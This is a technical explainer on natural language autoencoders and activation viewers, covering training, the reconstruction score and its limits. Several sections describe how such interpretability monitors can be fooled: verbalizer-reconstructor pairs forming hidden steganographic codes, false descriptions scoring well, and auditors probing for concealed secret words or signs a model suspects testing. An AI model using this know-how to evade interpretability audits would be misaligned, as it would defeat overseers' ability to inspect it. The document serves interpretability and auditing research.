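# Inspection tools that link text snippets to model activations and their generated descriptions

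## Activations, generated descriptions and the viewers that connect them

An activation viewer is a research tool for looking inside a language model. It shows a passage of text, lets the reader pick a word or part of a word, and displays a plain-English description of the model's internal state at that point. The internal state is a long list of numbers that people can't read, so a second language model writes the description, which may be false. The usual measure of a description's quality is a reconstruction score, which reflects how closely another model can rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Because a description can score well and still contain false statements, researchers want to see the text, the description and the score together, and a viewer puts them on one screen.

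Current viewers are mainly based on the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in May 2026.

### Tokens, layers and activations

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," followed by a line break, a language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or breaks. It replaces each token with a vector called its embedding, a list of numbers that has the same length for every token, typically thousands. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each position, a layer computes a result from the vector there and the vectors at earlier positions, then adds that result to the position's vector. The running total at a position is called the residual stream. Here, an activation means the residual stream at one layer for one token position. The word "carrot" has one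 activation after layer 20 and a slightly different one after layer 21.

Information moves only from left to right, so the activation at "carrot" cannot depend on "grab it", which comes later. The activation at the line break can carry information about the whole line and preparation for the next one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, gave this line to Claude Opus 4.6 as the opening of a rhyming couplet. The description at the line break pointed to a second line ending in "rabbit", a word that does not appear in the first line and that the model had not yet written. Earlier work with a different method had found the same sort of plan in a smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5. Activations are worth reading mainly because they can contain more than the text so far, which is already on the screen.

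### Describing a component and describing an activation

Older tools describe parts of a model, such as a neuron, a single unit in the feed-forward half of a layer that responds strongly to some tokens and weakly or not at all to others. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) survey the standard way to label a neuron. Researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the snippets on which the neuron responds most, and ask a language model what the snippets have in common. In their example, one snippet is about childhood memories, another is about a rewarding career, and the label is "Personal experiences or opinions". In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* applied this procedure to every neuron in GPT-2, using GPT-4 to write the labels and to score them by how well they predicted the neuron's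 responses. Most scores were poor, and Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons reached 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Part of the reason is that many neurons have no single meaning to find. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their remedy was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns a large set of directions in activation space and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them:

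x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here x is the activation, b is a constant vector, each d is a learned direction (a "feature"), and each f is the strength of that feature on this token. Most features have a strength of zero on most tokens. Bricken and colleagues' main run extracted 4,096 features from a layer of 512 neurons, and the features were much easier to label than the neurons. One feature is active on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active.

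This kind of label is attached to the component and stays the same whatever text the model is processing. To read the activation at the end of the carrot line with an SAE, a researcher lists the features active there and infers their combined meaning from their labels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the result can only be a combination of items from a fixed vocabulary, with gaps in its coverage that are hard to predict. A verbalizer, the half of an NLA that describes activations, writes new text directly from that single activation vector, so its description can be as specific as English allows.

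The extra freedom makes the text harder to check. "Arabic script" is a generalisation that anyone can test by looking for tokens where the feature is active but there is no Arabic. A description of the activation at one line break in one poem applies only to that activation, so it can't be tested on other snippets. The NLA instead checks the description by trying to rebuild the activation vector from it.

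The two approaches can overlap. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a model to write a label for an SAE feature from the feature's direction alone, without example snippets. The technique is close to an NLA's, but the label still describes a component.

### The two halves of a natural language autoencoder

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) involves three copies of one language model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists them: the target model, which stays frozen and supplies the activations; the activation verbalizer (AV), which turns an activation into text; and the activation reconstructor (AR), which turns the text back into an activation. Anthropic calls the text an "explanation", though "description" is more neutral.

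The verbalizer is a full-size copy of the target. It is given a fixed prompt in which it is an AI researcher studying activation vectors and must write four or five short pieces of text about a particular vector. The software replaces the embedding of a dummy token in the prompt with the activation, rescaled to a suitable length. The verbalizer then generates text as usual, one token at a time.

The verbalizer never receives the snippet. Anything the description gets right about the carrot line must have come through the vector or from a good guess, and the verbalizer can guess well because it is a capable language model. For the line break, it produced five paragraphs, each opening with a short heading. They covered the joke-poem format, the informal tone and the expected arrival of a rabbit, but they also quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt.

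The reconstructor is a shortened copy of the model. If the activation came from layer 20, the reconstructor keeps only the first 20 layers. It processes the description inside another fixed prompt that presents it as a text to summarise, and the software takes the layer-20 activation at the prompt's last token. This activation can't be used directly because, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a model that has just read a description is in a different region of activation space from a model in the middle of the original text. A learned affine map (multiply by a matrix, then add a vector) moves the activation from the first region to the second. The output is the reconstruction, and its squared distance from the original activation is the error.

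### Training

Writing h for the original activation, z for the description and AR(z) for the reconstruction, training tries to minimise the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

over activations drawn from a large body of text and over descriptions that the verbalizer generates for them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to length one.

If training starts from plain copies of the target model, the verbalizer produces nonsense because it has never received a layer-20 activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore began with a warm start. They cut text snippets off at random points, recorded the activation at the last token of each, and had Claude Opus 4.5 write about each truncated snippet. They then trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's text from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from Claude's text.

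Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call these texts summaries, though the word understates how much interpretation went into them. The prompt asked Claude for the four or five features a language model would rely on most to predict what comes next, ending with the role of the final token. For a history passage that broke off in the middle of the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty", Claude noted the unfinished name, the chronicle style and the cabinet meeting about to be described. The researchers concede that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and that it brings in biases they did not study carefully. The finished NLA's short headed paragraphs come from this stage. Some of their content presumably does too, because the verbalizer was first trained on Claude's guesses, made from the text alone, about what another model might be computing.

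The warm start brings the fraction of variance explained (FVE) to roughly 0.3 to 0.4, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect recovery. Joint training then raises it further. On each batch, the verbalizer writes descriptions and the system updates its two halves using different methods.

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression, with the description as input and the true activation as the target. Calculus gives the direction in which to adjust each of its weights, but the same calculation does not extend back to the verbalizer, which produces text by sampling words. The researchers therefore train the verbalizer with reinforcement learning, using the negative of the reconstruction error as the reward. In the version for open models (those whose weights anyone can download), the verbalizer generates several descriptions of the same activation,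 the reconstructor scores each one, and the update makes the better-scoring descriptions more likely. Each step treats the reconstructor as fixed when scoring descriptions.

The verbalizer's training also includes a Kullback–Leibler penalty, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Šekrst and Geld explain that it compares the verbalizer's next-token probabilities with those it had just after the warm start, so departing from the original style helps only if the gain in reward outweighs the penalty.

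The three Claude NLAs in the paper finished with an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8. FVE rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain took much longer than the one before. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the reinforcement learning stage raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors.

This objective does not require descriptions to be true, or even readable, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state. In their early experiments without the warm start, some runs collapsed into garbled text while the FVE went up, because the reconstructor could still decode the text and the reward measures only decoding. The warm start and the penalty guard against this by keeping the verbalizer close to fluent English. They do less to prevent false descriptions, since the penalty does not apply to a fluent falsehood in the right style.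 Over the course of training, the Claude NLAs' writing got worse and the rate of false claims about the snippet stayed roughly flat, even as reconstruction improved and the descriptions became more informative on the researchers' tests.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, attributes the gap to how the loss is computed. The loss scores each description against a single target activation and never compares it with a competing description of the same activation, so training does not reward the verbalizer for ruling out a false one.

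### Where the method came from

NLAs grew out of an attempt to train models to answer questions about activations. Pan and colleagues' LatentQA (2024) supplied the first widely used dataset. It used activations from conversations where the researchers knew some fact because an instruction in the conversation had introduced it. In one example, the user has told the assistant to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics. The training question is how the assistant engages the user, and the right answer mentions the paradoxes.

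In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) widened the training to include classification tasks and the prediction of nearby text, and called the resulting models activation oracles. They demonstrated one on a model fine-tuned to play Taboo, in which it had to lead the user to a secret word without saying it. From the model's activations, the oracle recovered both the aim of the game and the word, "tree". The NLA paper's three lead authors also co-wrote *Activation Oracles*.

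Oracles have two drawbacks that an NLA is meant to avoid. First, their supervised training needs activations whose contents somebody already knows, which limits it to a narrow range of cases. Second, the question can suggest the answer. An oracle asked whether a model represents the user as Russian might say yes just because that is plausible, whereas a verbalizer that mentions Russian does so without being asked about it. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that the public oracles for Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, were vague and tended to make up details confidently when pressed for specifics. Many of their apparent successes came from reconstructing the nearby text and answering from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes using better conversational data and activations from several layers and positions at once. Oracles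 also remain more convenient for anyone who already knows what to ask.

Several people have had the idea of checking a description by turning it back into an activation. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed something similar in 2023 and called it a Consistency Lens. Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method as Anthropic and reported it in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. The method uses a supervised warm-up on about 50,000 examples, then 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning on middle-layer activations of Qwen3-8B, with reconstruction as the reward and a penalty for drift.

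Chalnev was lukewarm about the results. The descriptions tended to keep the structure of a scene but change the particulars, so that Alice giving apples to Bob became Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev also doubted that one could distinguish between what the describing model had read from the activation and what it had inferred while writing. The Anthropic paper trained NLAs on much larger models and tried them in real audits, but it acknowledges that the same worry applies to its verbalizers. By September 2026, *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) was treating oracles and NLAs as the field's two representative methods, while noting that their output can still be incomplete or factually wrong.

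### What a viewer links, and who uses one

A viewer links five things: the snippet, a token position in it, the activation at that position and a stated layer, the description the verbalizer wrote for that activation, and a score for how well the reconstructor recovered the activation from the description. For the carrot line, a reader would click on the line break, see the five paragraphs about a comic poem and a rabbit, and compare them with the line. The viewer doesn't show the activation, but the record has to identify it exactly, because the same words in a different context or at a different layer would give a different vector and a different description.

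The heaviest users so far are probably the people who audit models before release. Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Automated auditors use them too, since a language model can search and summarise descriptions like any other text. Outside Anthropic, anyone can try an online demonstration on Neuronpedia, a site for interpretability tools, or download a trained pair. Hugging Face's *NLA Models* lists pairs for the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The page for one of the verbalizers, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, gives its layer (20) and its FVE on the training data (0.752).

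One Opus 4.6 case shows what an auditor can learn by reading the descriptions token by token. An early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In one such conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka", which looked like the obvious trigger. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They began to suspect training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, and they later found such examples.

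## What the reconstruction score measures and what it misses

The auditors traced the Russian replies to bad training examples by reading descriptions. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is useful for training an NLA and for noticing when one has broken, but it is a poor guide to whether any particular sentence in a description is true.

### The definition, and why the corpus matters

Write h for an activation, ĥ for its reconstruction, and μ for the mean of all the activations in the test set. Then

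FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − μ‖²)

The numerator is the reconstruction error that training is designed to reduce. The denominator is the error from always outputting μ, regardless of the description. FVE is negative when the numerator is larger than the denominator.

Because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use activations of length one, both halves simplify. In the bottom half, the square expands to ‖h‖² − 2h·μ + ‖μ‖². The first term is 1, and because the average of h is μ, the middle term averages −2‖μ‖². That leaves 1 − ‖μ‖². In the top half, if the reconstruction also has length one, ‖h − ĥ‖² equals 2(1 − cos), where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles. So

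FVE = 1 − 2(1 − cos) / (1 − ‖μ‖²)

with cos averaged over the set.

The quantity ‖μ‖² reflects how much the activations in the set have in common. It is 1 if they are all identical and near 0 if they are spread evenly over all directions. It depends on the target model, the layer and the test text, not on the quality of the descriptions.

Equally close reconstructions can give different FVEs on different corpora. Suppose an NLA's reconstructions have an average cosine of 0.9 with the originals, so the top of the fraction is 0.2. On a corpus where ‖μ‖² is 0.5, the FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.60. On a corpus where ‖μ‖² is 0.2, it is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. An FVE of zero, which means the reconstructions are no better than guessing the mean, corresponds to an average cosine of 0.75 on the first corpus and 0.6 on the second.

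A narrow test set tends to have a longer mean because its activations resemble each other. An NLA tested only on Python files would therefore probably get a lower FVE than one with the same average cosine on a mixture of novels, forums and code. An FVE is hard to interpret without its corpus and layer, and comparisons between models are unreliable even with that information. Comparisons between two checkpoints of one NLA on the same text are much more reliable.

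The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than the NLAs for the two smaller Haiku models, yet it did best on four of the five tests that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran. They caution against treating the three FVE curves as a controlled comparison, because the models and training budgets also differed.

### Evidence that the score tracks something real

FVE needs no labelled data, and during training it has mostly risen together with measures that do. The five tests use facts that an activation should contain, such as a user's gender or occupation when the conversation reveals it. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes another test, in which the target model reads about thirty multiple-choice questions with a black square beside one option in each. The square always marks the correct answer in some transcripts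 and always marks a wrong one in others, and the test checks whether the description correctly reports which.

Performance on these tests improved as FVE rose for all three Claude models. Some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the missing information may not be in the chosen activation, that the test may be noisy, or that some information is hard to put into words even for a perfect verbalizer. They also acknowledge that a language model given the whole snippet would probably do well on all five tests. The results are therefore evidence that the descriptions carry more information as FVE rises, but the tests do not measure whether an NLA reveals anything that reading the snippet would not.

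A high score could in principle come from steganography, the hiding of a message in ordinary text. The verbalizer might learn to encode facts about the activation in its choice of synonyms or the order of its paragraphs, and the reconstructor might learn to decode them, without a human reader noticing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting descriptions and measuring the FVE again. Translation would have destroyed a code that depended on exact wording, but paraphrasing a description, shuffling its paragraphs and translating it into French each lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow over training.

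Dingeto (2026, *Train the Model, Not the Reader*) ran a harsher version on the released NLA for layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, using a cosine-based score.

| Change to the description | Share of the score that remains |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Mask function words, such as "the" and "of" | 85% |
| Substitute synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Mask content words | 4% |

The reconstructor evidently relies on the content words and, to some extent, on how they fit together, which is roughly what one would hope for from an English description.

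Two of the Anthropic rewrites lowered the FVE substantially. One removed contradictory claims from a description, and the other compressed it to two or three sentences. Both discard information, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't regard the drop as clear evidence of a code. Still, readers would generally prefer a description without contradictions, even though removing them lowered the score. If a description offers three incompatible endings for a couplet, at most one can be right, but the spread of guesses may help the reconstructor more than any single guess would.

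### Good reconstruction from false descriptions

In the most direct test of whether the score depends on the descriptions being true, researchers retrained the Qwen2.5-7B NLA from different warm starts. They used Anthropic's released code with a fifth of the documents and changed only the texts that Claude wrote for the warm start. They gave Claude the usual prompt for the control. For the main experiment, they told Claude to identify the snippet's important features and then write related but entirely false statements.

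Claude mostly complied. Given an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, it wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages and that the text was partway through a list of exactly seven grains. But it correctly quoted the snippet's last word, "wheat".

After training, the researchers ran both NLAs on 1,000 new snippets and had Claude Opus 4.8 split each description into claims and grade each claim against the snippet, with partial credit. They call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the snippet, because nobody knows for certain what is true of the underlying computation.

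| | Usual warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE of the reconstructor on Claude's texts | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs have about the same final FVE, although one makes roughly ten times as many true claims as the other. Reinforcement learning closed nearly the whole gap in reconstruction without making the second NLA noticeably more truthful. In the first NLA, the share of plausible claims fell by almost two thirds while reconstruction improved. This is worse than the result for the Claude NLAs, where the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

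One test snippet, about gym equipment, broke off in the middle of the word "exercise". Both NLAs reported the fragment "exer" and gave exercise as the theme. The normally trained one also described the text as marketing for the rehabilitation of elderly and disabled people, and the other said it described a book on designing exercises. Neither detail was in the snippet, which explained how to follow a set on a squat machine with manual resistance.

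The researchers offer two explanations for why the score stays so high. One is that a few correct items, above all the final token, account for most of it. The other is that false claims can be informative if they follow a regular pattern. If Claude tends to invent Portuguese fishing villages for texts about folk crafts, a reconstructor can learn that "Portuguese fishing villages" indicates folk crafts. The reconstructor needs descriptions to relate consistently to activations, but the words don't have to carry their ordinary meaning.

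The training removes some kinds of useless text. In another run, the researchers appended a sentence to every one of Claude's texts saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to add it, and reinforcement learning eliminated it in under 100 steps. When they instead had Claude work a love of Carthage into its analysis, mentions fell to 9% of descriptions after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. This is probably because descriptions are limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation uses up space without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart. A false statement that varies with the activation can survive because it helps the reconstructor distinguish them.

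The exact percentages call for caution because the model was small and fairly old, the training set was small, and the share of true claims depends on how the judge splits and grades them. Dingeto measured a false-claim rate of about 75% in a random sample of descriptions, which is high but well below 92%. The Opus 4.6 NLA has a much lower rate still, particularly for claims about broad themes, even though its FVE is only about 0.61. The comparison is loose because the corpora and models differ, but it doesn't support the idea that an NLA with a higher FVE is more truthful.

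### Which claims the reconstruction depends on

A description might score well because most of its claims contribute a little or because a few contribute a lot. To find out which, Dingeto altered claims one at a time. A language model picks out the salient, specific claims in a description and changes only one of them to a false alternative. For example, it might change a treaty's date from 1987 to 1994. The reconstructor then processes both versions. If the score falls by more than a set threshold, the claim counts as grounded, meaning the reconstruction depends on it.

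Across 1,517 claims from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. The reconstructor did well overall, with an average score of 0.84 on the original descriptions, but changing the facts in them barely affected the score.

The test result depends heavily on the quality of the edits. Dingeto first compared two models as editors. One made clean edits only 68.4% of the time and otherwise tended to rewrite the surrounding material too, which inflated the apparent grounding about sevenfold. The other, Gemma-4-12B, made clean edits 99.3% of the time, and the published figures use its edits. Anyone repeating the test in a viewer would need to check the edits before trusting the result.

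The 0.84 is not an FVE. Dingeto subtracts the mean from the activation and from the reconstruction, takes the cosine between what remains, and rescales the result:

score = (cosine − floor) / (1 − floor)

The score is rescaled so that 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect match in direction. Chance is set by the floor, which is the average cosine between reconstructions and the wrong activations. The measured floor was −0.001, so the rescaling changes almost nothing here. The score can't be compared directly with FVE, because cosine ignores the length of the vectors and FVE uses squared distance. If every activation had a centred cosine of exactly 0.84, the best possible FVE would be 0.84², or about 0.71. Comparing 0.84 with the FVE of 0.752 on the model's own page would therefore wrongly suggest an improvement.

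The 2% is a lower bound, because the audit can miss claims that do reflect something in the activation. It relies on changes in the reconstruction, and the reconstructor is not very sensitive. In one control, Dingeto appended candidate topics to descriptions and ranked them by reconstruction. The ranking succeeded only 28% of the time in recovering a topic that the activation was known to encode. Repetition probably hides some grounding as well, because NLA descriptions often make the same point in several paragraphs, and an edit to one mention leaves the others in place.

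Dingeto therefore puts more weight on a comparison that does not involve the reconstructor. It uses probes, which are simple linear classifiers trained to read a given fact from an activation. After correction for chance, probes recovered specific facts about the snippet with roughly 6% accuracy and its general topic with 18%. Averaging activations over positions raised the topic figure to about 50%. Much of the specific detail seems not to be in the activation in a form that a linear probe can read. If so, a verbalizer that has learned to write in specifics will have to make them up, and they will be of little use to the reconstructor.

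Training for grounding directly did not help either. Dingeto tried two methods that rewarded the verbalizer when its clauses affected the reconstruction. The reward rose, but the share of grounded claims in the separate audit did not change. The verbalizer had learned to merge and repackage its sentences, which changed the units the reward counted.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got a somewhat more encouraging result by deleting claims from Opus 4.6 descriptions. On average, removing a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than removing a false one, and removing a false but relevant claim increased it more than removing an irrelevant one. The pattern was noisy in individual transcripts, and they conclude that the reconstructor is only a weak check on single claims. The two experiments are compatible because deletion removes the topic words along with the detail, while a minimal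 edit changes only the detail. If the reconstructor relies mainly on the gist, deletion would increase the error more than a minimal edit.

A grounded claim can also be false. Dingeto trained small models on stories written from a template, so the true contents of every activation were known. One story was about Mia, a forest and a compass. The generated description placed Mia at the market with a mirror, but still scored 0.94. Replacing either "market" or "mirror" with another word lowered the score by about 0.1, so the reconstructor was using both words even though they were wrong. The verbalizer and the reconstructor had developed a private code of the kind that the rewording tests are meant to detect.

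Dingeto found such codes in all five runs with standard training by replacing the reconstructor with one that had never trained on the verbalizer's output. After the replacement, the share of grounded claims in the affected parts of the story fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims stayed grounded. These are toy models with a few dozen possible words, and the rewording tests on full-size NLAs found little sign of similar codes. But those tests do not fully rule them out, because a paraphrase that replaces "market" with "bazaar" might preserve such a code.

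For these reasons, the score is bad at detecting false claims in descriptions, especially when someone is trying to evade detection. In another experiment, on the small open model Pythia-160M, Dingeto replaced a true word in a description with a false one. A randomly chosen false word lowered the score by 0.173, while the least damaging one lowered it by 0.022, about 87% less.

### How much the snippet's own words are worth

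A reconstructor can achieve a good part of an FVE of 0.7 from the last few words of the snippet alone, so a score that high doesn't necessarily mean the description has captured most of the model's internal state. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B on the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64 on new documents.

They did this because they were worried about one of their own designs, an NLA that receives activations from 12 consecutive positions instead of one. It reached an FVE of about 0.8, but its descriptions had started to copy the text. The longest run of tokens a description shared with the document averaged 11.2, against 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. The 0.8 looks less impressive next to the 12-token baseline, which leaves a share of 0.36 unexplained, compared with 0.20 for this NLA. Bazzani and Mossing say the copying does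 not yet seem to be a major problem on their evaluations.

A follow-up to the warm-start experiments trained a Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer to quote the last 64 tokens instead of analysing them. A reconstructor given the real 64 tokens reached an FVE of 0.81. The verbalizer was bad at recovering those tokens from a single activation, and after the warm start the quoting NLA scored only 0.19, compared with 0.35 for an ordinary NLA trained alongside it. After reinforcement learning, both NLAs scored 0.67, but the quoting NLA's extracts were made up. For a text about paleo recipes, it wrote a loose imitation of a diet cookbook that ended on "macaron", the text's actual last token. This was a quick experiment, and its author has limited confidence in it. Still, verbalizers that wrote analyses, deliberate falsehoods and fake quotations have all reached an FVE between 0.67 and 0.70 on the same model.

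One of Dingeto's controls seems to contradict this. When the released Qwen2.5-7B reconstructor received the raw snippet instead of a description, the score dropped from 0.84 to 0.27, which suggests that descriptions contain a lot that the snippet does not. But that reconstructor had been trained only on descriptions. Dingeto attributes part of the drop to this mismatch, though not most of it. The mismatch may explain more, given how well reconstructors do when trained on raw text.

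Someone using a viewer can already see the snippet, so they want a description to add what the snippet doesn't show, such as the rabbit at the end of the carrot line. FVE depends only on how much a description reduces the error, and repeating the snippet's last three words reduces it a great deal.

### Training past the point of usefulness

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether longer training makes an NLA steadily more useful, as one might expect given that training rewards reconstruction. They used Qwen3-8B and four versions of the training recipe, with three runs of each, and measured performance on a range of tasks throughout training. Mossing also worked on the original Anthropic paper.

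Performance on every task improved sharply over the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing a secret word that the target model had learned to conceal, and at reporting a concept that the researchers had added to its activations. Their performance stayed about level at guessing the age of a blog's author and at telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They got worse at naming a technique that the model might have used to solve a maths problem, and at identifying the period in which a book was written. The reconstruction reward was still improving when the runs ended at step 500.

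Bazzani and Mossing offer a different explanation for each pattern. When performance is flat, the activation may not contain the information, in which case more training won't help. When performance is still rising, the objective rewards the information and the verbalizer hasn't finished learning to report it. Declines are more troubling, because the activation contains the information and the verbalizer used to report it. That information may contribute less to the reconstruction than other things the verbalizer could write in the same space. For example, a mention of Vieta's formula, which relates an equation's coefficients to its solutions, might interest an auditor a great deal but barely change the reconstructed vector.

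This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits how the objective works. A description has a limited number of tokens, and training fills them with whatever reduces the squared error most. Squared error gives more weight to directions in activation space along which the activations vary more, and there is no reason to expect those to be the directions an auditor cares about most.

Other results from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest the same. They fine-tuned versions of the Opus 4.6 verbalizer from four stages of training to answer questions about activations. Versions from later stages were not consistently better, and the one from the warm start sometimes did best. Their training reward had used the logarithm of the reconstruction error. They found informally that removing the logarithm could make the descriptions more coherent and much better written at the same FVE, although it slowed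 training and slightly worsened one set of test results.

Rewarding accurate claims instead of reconstruction doesn't fully solve the problem either. When Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for accuracy throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. A description that only says a text is "an academic event or presentation announcement" is unlikely to be wrong, but it is also unlikely to be useful. Applying the same reward briefly at the end of training worked much better.

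### What an average hides

FVE is an average over a set of activations, so it can hide large differences between them. Suppose 90% of the tokens in a test set have an error equal to 0.2 of the baseline and 10% have an error of 0.7. The FVE is 1 − (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.75, the same as if every token had an error of 0.25. If the 10% are the tokens an auditor wants to read, 0.75 greatly overstates how well their activations are reconstructed.

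A researcher used the released NLA for Gemma-3-12B to generate descriptions for 20,000 random tokens of ordinary text and 20,000 tokens of chat, then sorted them by reconstruction error. Whole words were easy to reconstruct, while spaces and punctuation marks were hard. This is probably because a word like "rhythmic" already reveals much of what the model is processing, whereas a space can occur in any context. The line break after "grab it", where the description revealed the plan to end on "rabbit", is one of these difficult tokens. In a preliminary finding on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, reconstruction also seems to be worse where the target model goes on to give a wrong answer.

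Information is also unevenly spread within each description. Nearly all the Gemma NLA's descriptions have three paragraphs. The first describes the type of document, the second quotes or paraphrases some of the context, and the third covers the final token. The same researcher deleted paragraphs and repeated the reconstruction. Deleting the first two together did little harm, while deleting the third alone increased the error much more. Replacing paragraphs with ones from another randomly chosen description was consistently worse than deleting them, which suggests that the reconstructor does use the opening paragraphs and that wrong ones can make the reconstruction worse.

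The layout comes from the warm-start prompt. The group that ran the false warm start later built on the Gemma result by training a Qwen2.5-7B NLA on only the last paragraph of each of Claude's texts. It reached an FVE of 0.67 in 540 steps, compared with 0.70 for the full version after about 780. Their NLA with the false warm start also had a last paragraph that usually named the last token correctly, so this result partly explains its score of 0.68.

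In an experiment on Qwen3-8B, a small penalty on the number of tokens made descriptions about 28% shorter with practically no change in FVE (+0.007). A penalty twice as large made them about 40% shorter and lowered FVE by 0.015. Much of the text in an ordinary description is therefore stylistic or contributes very little to the reconstruction.

This matters because people tend to read a description from the top. The opening paragraphs contain the claims about genre, audience and purpose, and an auditor would look there for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. If the Claude NLAs behave like the Gemma one, the score is mostly evidence for the accuracy of the paragraph about the last token, which is also the easiest to check by eye. Nobody has published the same deletion test for the Claude NLAs, whose descriptions are longer and richer, so it isn't clear how well the result applies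 to them.

### What to take from the text and what from the score

Someone with the snippet and the description side by side can notice several things that have little or no effect on FVE:

- A quotation, name or date that does not appear in the snippet.
- Two claims that cannot both be true.
- A paragraph that only repeats the end of the snippet.
- A claim so vague that it would fit almost any text.
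- A specific and surprising claim, such as a mention of Russian in an English conversation, that would justify a follow-up experiment.

The score and the tests that use it supply information that reading cannot:

- **Whether the description fits this activation in particular.** A language model can write a convincing account of a snippet without access to any activation, and it would look much like an NLA's. Scoring the description against the right activation and against wrong ones separates the two cases.
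- **How much the description leaves out.** Every sentence in a description may be true while most of the vector remains unexplained, and nothing in the prose would give this away.
- **Whether the reconstructor is using the ordinary meaning of the words.** Paraphrasing the text, or passing it to a reconstructor that trained separately, can expose a code that looks like normal English.
- **Whether a given claim makes any difference.** Two equally confident sentences can have very different effects on the reconstruction, and only altering or deleting them will show it.

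## Building the pipeline from snippet to description

The software behind a viewer runs the target model, the verbalizer and the reconstructor in turn. Mistakes in connecting them rarely cause an error message, because the verbalizer produces fluent English for any vector it receives. A user could therefore read descriptions of the wrong token without noticing.

### Extracting the activation

The pipeline first splits the snippet into the tokens the target model expects. Plain text such as the carrot line can go in as it is. A conversation needs the model's chat template, which adds special tokens to mark each turn and its speaker. Templates can also add other text. Qwen2.5's template, for example, inserts a default system message if the caller doesn't supply one. These additions become part of the model's context, so they change the activations and shift the position of every later token.

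A model may have different activations when it reads another model's replies than when it reads its own. For this reason, *Some observations about NLA explanations*, which sorts Gemma-3-12B's tokens by reconstruction error, uses transcripts in which Gemma regenerated every assistant turn. An auditor investigating a real transcript would keep the original replies.

The target model then processes the tokens, and the software saves each position's activation at the NLA's layer. One pass covers the whole snippet because no activation depends on later tokens.

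Layer numbers often cause confusion. Transformers, the Hugging Face library that much of the published code uses, returns a list called `hidden_states`. Entry 0 holds the embeddings, and entry 1 holds the output of the first layer. *Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder*, AlexWortega's independent reproduction built on Anthropic's code, counts layers from 0. "Layer 18" is therefore the nineteenth layer, and its output is in `hidden_states[19]`. By the same convention, the activations for Anthropic's layer-20 Qwen2.5-7B NLA are in `hidden_states[21]`.

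But andyx10's *Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct-NLA-L18* takes the output of "block 18" from `hidden_states[18]`, one layer earlier. Anyone using a verbalizer should copy the index from the code that produced its training data, whatever the layer's label.

### Inserting it and sampling descriptions

Activations vary in length, and the verbalizer trained on vectors of one fixed length. The software therefore rescales each activation h before inserting it:

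v = α · h / ‖h‖

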